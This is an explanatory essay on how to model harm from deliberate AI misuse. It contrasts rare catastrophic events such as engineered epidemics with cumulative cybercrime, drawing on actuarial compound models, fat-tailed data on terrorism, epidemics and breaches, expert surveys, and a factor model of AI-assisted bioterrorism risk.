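# AI misuse risk models: single catastrophic events and harm that accumulates from many small attacks

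## How does harm from one event differ from harm that adds up?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as stealing money or attacking a population. It does not include accidents or cases where a system escapes its operators' control. Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that oversee them, use risk models to estimate in advance how much harm misuse could cause. A risk model describes the steps that lead from something a system can do to deaths or losses, sometimes with probabilities for the steps. Some risk models focus on one rare event that kills very many people, while others focus on a large number of cheap crimes whose losses add up over a year.

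An epidemic is the usual example of the rare event. Suppose a small group wants to release a pathogen but lacks some of the necessary knowledge, and an AI model provides it. If the group succeeds once, the disease spreads from person to person, which causes nearly all of the deaths without any further attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes such a case as a chain from a hazard (a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) to an event (the release of an agent) to a consequence (mass injury and loss of life).

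Now suppose that over a year, thousands of criminals, most of them strangers to one another, use AI models for phishing (imitating a trusted sender to get passwords or payments), extortion and fraud. The models write the messages and keep up conversations with victims. Each victim loses some money, few of the losses make the news, and much the same happens the next year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes cybercrime as cumulative in this way.

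The epidemic causes single-event harm, which comes from one occurrence, while the frauds cause aggregate harm, which is the total from many separate occurrences over a period, usually a year.

### Baseline, uplift, frequency and severity

Each of these cases is a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what steps and with what result. Chin prefers the broader term "risk modelling" for AI in general because "threat" implies an attacker and some AI risks have none, but the epidemic and the frauds both have attackers.

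Criminals committed fraud before language models existed, so the harm that AI adds is smaller than the total harm from AI-assisted fraud. Baseline harm is the harm that would occur without the AI system in question. Lukosiute and colleagues put the baseline for cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, counting direct losses, the cost of responding to incidents and spending on defence, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Uplift is the increase in attackers' attempts, chance of success or damage due to AI. Multiplying the baseline by the percentage increase gives the added harm, so a 20% uplift on $500 billion would add $100 billion a year. AI also helps defenders, so the net added harm could be lower, or even negative.

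Deliberate epidemics have no running total of harm to scale up, so the baseline is a small yearly probability, and uplift is a change in that probability. If AI doubled the chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, almost every year would still pass without a deliberate epidemic.

Insurers distinguish the frequency of losses from their severity. Sherwood (2023), in *Non-Life Perils and Coverages*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook on risk, defines frequency as the number of claims or occurrences per unit of exposure (per vehicle, say) and severity as the size of each one. For AI misuse, frequency is how many harmful events to expect in a year, and severity is how much harm one event does, in deaths or money. The distinction is useful because different causes change each one. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, gives the example of an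 insurer that relaxes its standards for accepting customers. It may get more claims without getting bigger ones, while inflation makes claims bigger without making them more common. AI could affect either. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that automated targeting might raise the share of people who fall victim, that faster sorting of stolen data might raise the damage per incident, and that attacks on AI services themselves might add new kinds of crime.

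Expected harm combines frequency and severity into a yearly average, calculated by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. "Risk" often means expected harm, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and the product of its probability and its consequence. The last of these is expected harm. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time, at an average liability cost of $500,000, has an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. Most consultations cost nothing, and a few cost far more than $5,000. The average is a good guide to the yearly bill for a chatbot with thousands of users, but a much poorer guide to the harm in any given year from an event that may never happen in anyone's lifetime.

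### The compound model

Actuaries combine frequency and severity in what they call the collective risk model. The total loss in a year, S, is the sum of N separate losses:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Both the number of losses N and the size X of each loss are random. If the sizes all follow the same distribution and do not depend on the number, the average total is the average number times the average size:

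E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

The GovAI report contains a real sum of this form. Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that asked about six kinds of cybercrime. For each kind, they multiply the share of people who fell victim by the mean loss. About 1.08% of adults lost money to bank or card fraud, with a mean loss of $3,546, which contributes $38.37 per adult per year. Non-delivery scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, affected about three times as many people (3.2%), but the mean loss was only $117, so they contribute $3.74. The six kinds together total about $49 per adult per year.

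An average gives no information about how much the total swings from year to year. For that one needs the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars and is easier to read. *Quantifying Dependence Between Random Vectors* (2026), a mathematical paper that treats insurance claims as one application, gives the general formula:

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + (E[X])² × Var(N)

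The part with Var(X) is there because some losses are bigger than others, and the part with Var(N) because some years have more losses than others. If events arrive independently at a steady average rate λ, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. E[N] and Var(N) are then both λ, and the formula shrinks to the one that *Notes on risk theory* (2011) also derives:

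Var(S) = λ × E[X²]

Suppose every loss has the same size x and the expected yearly total is m. Then the expected number of events per year is λ = m/x, the variance of the yearly total is λx² = mx, and the standard deviation is √(mx). If each event becomes 100 times larger and 100 times rarer, the expected loss stays the same but the standard deviation becomes 10 times larger.

### Two risks with the same expected loss

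Risk A is 1,000,000 frauds in a year, each costing $10,000. Risk B is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of one event that costs $10 trillion. These are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of actual threats.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events per year | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Loss per event | $10,000 | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Standard deviation of the yearly loss | about $10 million | about $316 billion |
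| Chance of a year with no loss | practically zero | 99.9% |

For Risk A, the variance of the annual loss is 1,000,000 × ($10,000)², which gives a standard deviation of $10 million, or 0.1% of the expected loss. Almost every year costs between $9.97 billion and $10.03 billion. For Risk B, the variance is 0.001 × ($10 trillion)², which gives a standard deviation of about $316 billion, more than thirty times the expected loss. A year under Risk B costs either nothing or $10 trillion, never close to the expected $10 billion. Over a century, the expected total is $1 trillion for each risk. Risk A's total will be very close to that, while Risk B has about a 90% chance of causing no loss and about a 10% chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion or more.

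SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, uses a damage threshold of $1 billion for a single incident. No fraud in Risk A would reach that threshold, even if the number of frauds rose tenfold. Risk B exceeds any such threshold, but only in the one year it happens. Risk A would, however, exceed a $1 billion threshold for total annual damage every year.

Real risks are less tidy than those in the example. Real losses vary in size, and some event sizes may follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up much of the total. Real frauds are also not independent, because criminals share tools, and one successful police operation can stop many frauds at once. If the yearly number of frauds in Risk A had a standard deviation of 200,000, or 20% of the mean, instead of the 1,000 that the Poisson assumption implies, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would rise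 from $10 million to $2 billion. That is still less than a hundredth of the figure for Risk B, but Risk A's yearly loss varies so little in the example largely because the example assumes that frauds are independent.

A limitation that is probably more serious is that the standard deviation measures only chance. It treats the rate and size of events as known, and in practice nobody knows them well. The interval around the GovAI baseline spans a factor of ten, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to detect an AI-driven increase directly. Better surveys could narrow this uncertainty, since cybercrime produces new victims every year, but they can't do the same for Risk B. If its true probability were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and a hundred years without the event would barely help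 to tell the two apart. So although the table lists equal expected losses for the two risks, the figure for Risk B is less certain.

### Earlier versions of the distinction

The contrast predates the current debate about AI misuse. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers whether some future technology might devastate civilisation by default unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can cause it, as in his thought experiment where nuclear bombs are simple to make at home. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect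 is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming.

Bostrom's types do not correspond exactly to single-event and aggregate harm. A Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is either extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm, so it can include harm that adds up, such as hundreds of people each destroying one city. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year of work. If they produce one bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they produce a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The difficulty is the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ because one success does far more harm in the second. Type-1 and Type-2b differ largely in motive. Only people with very unusual values want to destroy a city, whereas the motives behind Type-2b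 harm, such as money, status and convenience, influence nearly everyone. Fraud fits neither description well, because only a small minority commit it but they do it for money.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems over time, until a modest shock sets off a collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the erosion of rights.

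The accumulative hypothesis makes a stronger claim than the compound model. In the model, losses add, so a million frauds do a million times the damage of one. Under the hypothesis, each disruption makes the next one worse, so a plain sum would understate the danger. Lukosiute and colleagues raise a milder form of this worry when they note that a growing volume of attacks could strain defenders and erode trust in digital systems, harms that their total leaves out. Kasirzadeh's case rests on a thought experiment and on analogies with power grids and financial markets, and it doesn't specify where the critical threshold would lie. It gives a reason to doubt that the sum captures all the harm, but no evidence of how far off the sum might be.

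Insurers divide losses in a similar way. Attritional losses are the steady, predictable stream of small claims in ordinary business, such as minor car accidents, according to *Definition:Attritional loss* in Insurer Brain, an unsigned online glossary. Catastrophe losses come from one large event that produces a surge of claims at once. Insurers price and reinsure the two separately, which makes sense given the figures for Risk A and Risk B, since a company can pay for Risk A out of premiums but Risk B would bankrupt it unless someone else shared the loss. A policyholder can sometimes make a catastrophe risk more like an attritional one. Sherwood mentions a shipper who splits a cargo among several ships so that one sinking cannot take all of it. If the cargo is split equally among ten ships that run the same risk independently, the expected loss stays the same and the variance falls to a tenth.

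The word "accumulation" causes confusion because insurers usually use it to mean many policies that suffer losses from the same event, which is single-event harm. In the UK government's *Lloyd's Manual*, for example, catastrophe insurance covers "an accumulation of losses arising from a catastrophic event". Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk builds up over years from many events.

Insurers also divide losses by the size of the event, which need not match the division between biology and computers. Insurer Brain's *Definition:Catastrophe losses* includes large-scale cyber incidents alongside hurricanes and earthquakes. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, warns that one extreme cyber incident could bring claims from policyholders across many lines of business at once. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) starts from the ordinary frequency-and-severity model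 and then adds dependence between losses, to allow for events that hit many firms. Conversely, biological attacks can cause harm that adds up. Someone who poisons a few people at a time with a toxin that does not spread between them adds to a yearly total, much as a fraudster does.

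## How fat are the tails of pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks?

Risk A and Risk B in the example above each had a single size of loss. Real epidemics, attacks and data breaches range from trivial to enormous, and whether past events give a usable average depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Heights are an easy case because nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) calculate what would happen if American heights had roughly the same average but followed a power law, the standard example of a fat-tailed distribution. About 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

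### The tail exponent

In a power-law tail, the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the size above which the law holds and α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, events above 1,000 deaths are ten times rarer than events above 100, and events above 1 million are ten times rarer than events above 100,000. The ratio is the same at every scale. A smaller α makes large events less rare, so the tail is fatter.

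We can see when an average exists by sorting events into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band below. Events in each band are 10^α times rarer and ten times larger than those in the band below, so they contribute 10^(1−α) times as much to the average.

| Tail exponent α | Contribution of each band, relative to the band below | Share of total harm from the largest 1% of events |
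|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 79% | 66% |
| 1 | 100% | undefined |
| 0.7 | 200% | undefined |

When α is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean, αm/(α−1). When α is 1, each band adds as much as the last, and when α is below 1, each band adds more. In both cases the sum has no limit and the mean is undefined. The average of the recorded events can still be calculated, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer, because eventually one event is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

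The last column comes from the same formula. The largest 1% of events are those above m × 0.01^(−1/α), and they account for a fraction 0.01^(1−1/α) of total harm.

An α slightly above 1 is also a problem, because the mean exists but a sample average usually falls below it. Take α = 1.1 and m = 1, which give a true mean of 11, and a record of 1,000 events. Half of such records will contain no event larger than about 745. The average in those records is typically a little over 5, less than half the true value, because most of the harm comes from events larger than any they contain. An analyst with one of these records would see a stable-looking average and have no warning that it was wrong.

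As α falls, the standard deviation becomes infinite before the mean does. The compound model in the previous section has a variance of λ × E[X²], and E[X²] is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. A risk with an α of 1.5 therefore has a finite expected yearly loss but an infinite standard deviation.

Papers use different conventions for reporting exponents. Some report the tail exponent, as above, and others report the exponent of the probability density (the curve that gives the relative frequency of each size), which is larger by 1. Papers of both kinds often call their exponent α. Some also use the tail index ξ, which is 1/α, where α is the tail exponent. It is easy to mistake a density exponent for a tail exponent, which makes a risk look much less extreme than it is. For example, a density exponent of 2.38 means that the largest 1% of events cause 28% of the harm, but someone who read it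 as a tail exponent would conclude that they cause 7%.

### Terrorist attacks

The 2.38 is an estimate by Clauset and colleagues, who used a database from the US National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. By June 2006 it held more than 28,000 incidents worldwide since 1968, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. They fitted a power law by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The law holds for the 547 attacks with 12 or more deaths, with a density exponent of 2.38 and a standard error of 0.06, so the tail exponent is about 1.38. For injuries the tail exponent is about 1.46. A goodness-of-fit test gave them no reason to doubt the power law for deaths, but led them to reject the log-normal, a common alternative in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.

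The average fatal attack in the database killed 4.35 people. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths it records, even though the database counts that day's attacks on Washington and Shanksville separately. Clauset and colleagues argue that an attack like the one on New York belongs statistically to the same distribution as the smaller attacks, though it may be an outlier operationally.

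With their fitted tail exponent of 1.38, an attack that kills at least 12 people has about a 0.055% chance of killing 2,749 or more. Across 547 such attacks, the expected number on that scale is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26%, or 20% to 34% if the exponent shifts by one standard error in either direction. An attack of this size was therefore less likely than not over those four decades, but not extremely unlikely. These estimates are rough because they assume that attacks are independent, which Clauset and colleagues call an idealisation, and rely on the fitted curve at sizes where there is almost no data.

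*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two proposed explanations for why the severity of attacks might follow a power law. In the first, from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, states and terrorists compete over which plans become attacks. The potential severity of plans grows exponentially while the chance that a plan is carried out falls exponentially, and the power law's exponent, α, depends only on these two rates. In the second, terrorist cells merge and break apart until their sizes follow a power law, and the model assumes that the severity of attacks scales with the size of cells. The paper describes knowledge of the underlying social and political processes as very limited.

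If something like the first explanation is right, AI could lower α as well as raise the number of attempts or their success rate. It would do so if it made plans grow in severity faster without helping the police to the same extent. A fall in α from 1.38 to 1.25 would double the chance that an attack with at least 12 deaths reaches the scale of 11 September. This extrapolates from what Clauset and colleagues call a toy model, so it is a reason to ask whether uplift changes the shape of the distribution, but not evidence that it has.

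### Epidemics

Epidemics appear to have a much fatter tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) studied the death tolls of major epidemics over about 2,500 years using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample, and concluded that epidemics are "extremely fat-tailed". *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) describes the tail exponent as "patently lower than 1", which means that the average death toll is undefined and should not be used for decisions.

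Taleb also points out that although the number of deaths has no mean, the exponential growth behind it is thin-tailed, meaning that values far above the average are very rare. If the logarithm of the death toll relative to some minimum m follows an exponential distribution with rate α, then the chance that the death toll exceeds x is e^(−α × ln(x/m)), which equals (m/x)^α, a power law. Contagion turns ordinary variation in how long or how fast a disease spreads into enormous variation in how many people die.

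The claim that α is below 1 depends on fitting a power law. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) refitted the data on the 72 historical epidemics and found that a power law with α = 0.344 fits those with more than about 33,000 deaths. But a log-normal fits the whole dataset, down to 1,000 deaths, and the two curves are very close together. A log-normal always has a finite mean, unlike a power law with α below 1. With the comment's parameters, that mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic.

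The power law and the log-normal diverge only where there are hardly any observations. For epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, the power law gives about a 2.9% chance of exceeding 1 billion deaths, and the log-normal gives about 0.4%. The data can't show which estimate is closer, because they cover 72 epidemics, the death tolls for the ancient ones are rough, and none killed 1 billion people.

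The power law also can't hold for arbitrarily large death tolls. Taken literally, it implies that about one in 70 epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths would kill over 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. There has to be a ceiling, which makes the mean finite but heavily dependent on the ceiling chosen. If no epidemic could kill more than 800 million people, the average on this fit would be about 38 million deaths, and if the limit were 8 billion, it would be about 170 million. Cirillo and Taleb use a technique they first developed for war casualties to get what they describe as a large but finite risk.

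Whether the mean is infinite seems to me less important than it sounds, because even under the log-normal, which has a finite mean, the largest 1% of epidemics would cause almost 90% of all deaths. The disagreement over α is between a very fat tail and an even fatter one. How to make decisions when expected harm is undefined is a separate problem.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

Every fraud in Risk A cost the same $10,000, but the sizes of data breaches have a fat tail. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the number of personal identities lost per breach follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), a later paper on insuring such risks, describes the data as 956 incidents in the United States between 2000 and 2008. The exponent was the same for businesses, schools, government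 bodies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable while total losses grew rapidly up to July 2006.

When the exponent is below 1, the running total grows faster than in proportion to time. Maillart and Sornette put the growth in stolen identities at t^(1/0.7), so doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if breaches are no more frequent. Pooling risks also stops working. The shipper gained by splitting a cargo, but if an insurer takes on more risks with an exponent of 0.7, its average loss per event rises.

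Maillart and Sornette trace the exponent to the sizes of organisations. Under Zipf's law, the number of organisations larger than S falls in proportion to 1/S, and they find that the largest possible breach grows as S^1.3. Together these give a tail exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is within the error of their estimate. Their explanation also implies that breach size has a limit, since no organisation can lose more records than it holds.

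The study's main weakness as evidence about harm is that it counts stolen identities rather than financial losses. A breach of 100 million records probably does not cost 100 times as much as a breach of 1 million. If costs grew only with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars, close to the figure for deaths in terrorist attacks, and the mean would be finite.

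Studies of cyber risk disagree less about whether large losses are common than about whether average losses are a reliable guide. The GovAI calculation relies on mean losses, which makes sense only if those means are stable. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* accepts that cyber risks are heavy-tailed and depend on one another, but argues that earlier research gives insurers no proven way to judge which risks are safe to pool. Both positions can be right, because they concern different victims. Losses from consumer fraud are limited, since a person can lose little more than their savings and what they can borrow. A large company or hospital system can lose far more, and some attacks, such as the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, hit many organisations at once.

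Even the averages for consumers may be unreliable. GovAI's figure for the mean loss from bank and card fraud is based on answers from only about 108 victims. If the losses have a fat tail, a sample that small has probably missed the largest ones and understated the mean.

So the view that cyber harm is steady and thin-tailed fits small frauds against individuals reasonably well, but the evidence on breaches of organisations contradicts it.

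### Why these records say little about a deliberate release

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains why power laws are attractive to people who study rare events. If small and large events follow the same law, researchers can use the frequency of small events to estimate how often large ones occur. Seismologists estimate the frequency of great earthquakes this way, which works because the same physical process produces both small and great earthquakes.

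Neither the record of past epidemics nor the record of terrorist attacks closely matches a deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. The epidemics of the past 2,500 years were, as far as anyone knows, almost all natural. A natural pathogen spreads from wherever it emerges, while an attacker chooses the pathogen, the place and the time, and can try again after a failure. Terrorists also make such choices, but nearly all the weapons in the terrorism record do not spread from victim to victim. Clauset and colleagues found that power laws persist when they separate attacks by type of weapon, but with different exponents, so even within terrorism the exponent for one weapon is a poor guide to another.

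Once a disease is spreading, its course depends on transmission, immunity and the public response, whoever started it, so the record of natural epidemics is still useful for estimating how much harm contagion can cause. But it can't show how often someone will attempt a release or how often an attempt will start an epidemic, which are the two numbers AI would change. A risk estimate fitted to natural epidemics could be too low, because an engineered pathogen might be worse than anything in the record, or too high, because most attackers might be too incompetent to cause an outbreak.

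### Asking experts instead

Without a usable record, one option is to ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030.

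For the category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and 12% assuming they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%.

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, or an intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, which displays the results, experts were to use the highest level that applied where several types of harm were possible. So a respondent who expected cyberattacks to cost $100 billion and kill no one should have answered "catastrophic". The study therefore does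 not support the opening of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, which reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

The wording also let experts count the total of many small losses instead of a single event, because it asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk over five years. On that reading, $100 billion is a low threshold. It amounts to $20 billion a year, or 4% of the GovAI baseline for cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues had started with a threshold of $10 billion and raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year, citing the GovAI report. But at the GovAI baseline, cybercrime losses pass the new threshold in less than three months.

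If the experts had counted the total cost of all AI-assisted cybercrime, many of them should have put the probability far above 21%. Presumably a good number were thinking of something rarer, or counting only the harm that AI adds. One participant asked in the comments whether the scale measured absolute harm or harm relative to a world without AI. The average combines these interpretations, and the category combines malware with biological and nuclear weapons, so the study cannot separate the risk of an engineered epidemic from the risk of costly cybercrime.

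The survey's top level has no upper limit, which is a serious problem when tails are fat. It groups a loss of $100 billion with one of more than $10 trillion, and 1 million deaths with human extinction. If losses above $100 billion followed a power law with an exponent of 1.1, about 63% of the expected harm in that level would come from outcomes above $10 trillion. Anyone using the survey to estimate expected harm would have to make their own assumption about how harm is distributed within the top level, and that assumption would matter most to the result.

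Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. They also note that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though for far worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths. The panel disagreed most about the tails, where better estimates would be most valuable. The ranking of risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

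### Scenarios and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose asking more specific questions. They divide catastrophes into those that have occurred, those someone has imagined and those nobody has thought of yet, and they want to deliberately move events from the third group to the second. They start from the habit of assuming that the worst past event is the worst that can happen, which they call the Lucretius problem, after Taleb.

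In each round, an agency, such as an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed account of one imagined catastrophe. Underwriters, whose job is to price insurance, independently estimate its yearly probability and the losses if it happens. The agency multiplies the two, adds the product to the estimates from earlier rounds and from real events, and publishes the result. The sum is the compound model from the previous section, but it uses judgement instead of data for the imagined events.

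Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst who skips the exercise would underestimate expected losses. If a scenario has yearly frequency λ and average loss ξ, and the analyst has a probability π of considering it anyway, the estimate is too low by (1−π) × λ × ξ on average. Risk B has an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so an analyst with a 30% chance of considering it would underestimate the yearly loss by $7 billion on average. The exercise helps most in the early rounds, before people have thought of the same scenarios informally.

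One precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which American insurers must estimate what they would lose in a specified attack that has never happened. But they mainly estimate losses and don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, which is the harder task for a deliberate epidemic. An insurer can work out its exposure in a city from a list of its policies there, but it has no similar list from which to work out how many people will try to start an epidemic.

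The model assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, in which case they would make the result noisier without pushing it up or down. But underwriters who read the same scenario and share the same background could easily err in the same direction, and more rounds would not remove that shared bias. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" without an actual catastrophe.

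Fat tails cause a further difficulty because the model assumes that the average loss is finite. This assumption holds for terrorism, with an exponent of 1.38, but fails for the power-law fit to epidemics unless losses are capped, and then the answer depends on the cap. The formulas for the precision of the estimates also use the variance of losses, which is infinite under both power-law fits.

Specific scenarios have an advantage over the MIT survey because they can restrain alarm as well as complacency. Underwriters find vague fears hard to price, but they can question particular steps in a detailed scenario. Each scenario is only one path among many, so a short list will understate the total risk, and a long list of overlapping scenarios will count some of the risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have worked through scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate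 risks they haven't imagined.

The framework is also designed to estimate only sudden jumps in risk. It could therefore help estimate the risk of a deliberate epidemic or an exceptionally large cyberattack, but it would leave out a gradual rise in fraud.

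## How much harm is expected from AI-assisted pandemics?

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so any estimate of the harm has to be built from a chain of smaller estimates, each with at least some evidence behind it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), another GovAI report, is the most detailed public attempt. AI companies regularly test whether their models can help people with dangerous biology, and Righetti tries to convert the scores on those tests into the number of additional deaths to expect.

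The report covers a single scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people acting on their own makes and releases a virus, and the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes states, terrorist organisations and agents that don't spread from person to person. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are the least able today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference, and suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

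### The six factors

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough education and money to try. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside it, such as police attention. R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year. E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The first five factors give the frequency of epidemics and D gives their severity, so this is the compound model with the frequency split into parts.

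The number of people is one of the best-supported inputs. Righetti starts from American degree statistics, counts only working-age people who could afford $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment, and extrapolates to the world. This gives about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in STEM and 200 million others.

Laboratory skill is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage it. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated success rates of 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. A larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates, after adjusting for how long people keep trying. Righetti settles on 20% and 1%, using influenza as the benchmark for difficulty.

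The estimate of how long would-be attackers persist comes from case studies of terrorist plots, with data on diets and gym memberships as a sanity check. Roughly half give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month are still going after a year. The survey's answers imply that most of the novices who succeed today come from that persistent minority. To make a large difference, an AI system would therefore have to help people succeed within three to six months.

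For the obstacles outside the laboratory, Righetti looks at past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of 48 attempts by individuals to get biological agents, 10 succeeded. Someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than the average plotter, so Righetti adjusts the rate upwards. The text puts the adjusted figure for novices at 50%, but the table that feeds the calculation uses 26%. With 50%, the final probability in the AI scenario would be nearly twice as high. (The summary tables also label this row as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, although the calculation treats it as a success rate.)

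Few people want to cause an epidemic, but their number is unknown, so Righetti compares several rates. About two people with STEM degrees in the past 30 years might plausibly have turned to an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which gives 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Americans have tried to assassinate their president at about ten times that rate. Righetti chose 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Across all 220 million people in the model, these rates imply two or three attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them hopeless. That is far more than public records show, so Righetti assumes that most attempts never become public. This is plausible, since some experts told Righetti that the number of Americans who set out to use ricin, a poison, is more than 30 times the number of public cases.

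Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%. Righetti multiplies the chances that a suitable virus is already known (40%), that the attacker picks it (50%) and that it spreads despite countermeasures (80%), then rounds the result, 16%, up to 20%. Much of the reasoning behind these numbers is private because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't check it.

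Righetti bases the estimate of deaths on natural epidemics. In most of the sources Righetti compares, the average death toll is between about 1 million and 4.5 million. It falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. Righetti uses 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### What AI changes in the model

In the AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI increases the share of STEM graduates who make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and a panel of judges finds that AI helps them produce satisfactory plans for an attack. The table gives Righetti's central values before and after AI. The last row is calculated from the others.

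| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of total risk | 76% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 3% → 18% |

For STEM graduates without AI, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, one of them would carry out an attack about every 640 years. Adding the other two groups and multiplying by 20% gives a 0.15% yearly probability of an epidemic, which is Righetti's result. With AI, the same calculation gives 1.1%, close to the 1.05% that Righetti reports from simulations.

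Much of this increase comes from assumptions other than the 10-percentage-point gain. If only the success rate of STEM graduates changed, the probability would rise from 0.15% to about 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of PhDs and makes the third group many times more capable, which takes the probability to 0.68%. The rest comes from assuming that more people will try once success is more likely, which doubles R for everyone without a PhD. Righetti presents these as indirect effects of an AI system good enough to meet the first condition. They are plausible, but a trial that measured the 10-point gain would not test them.

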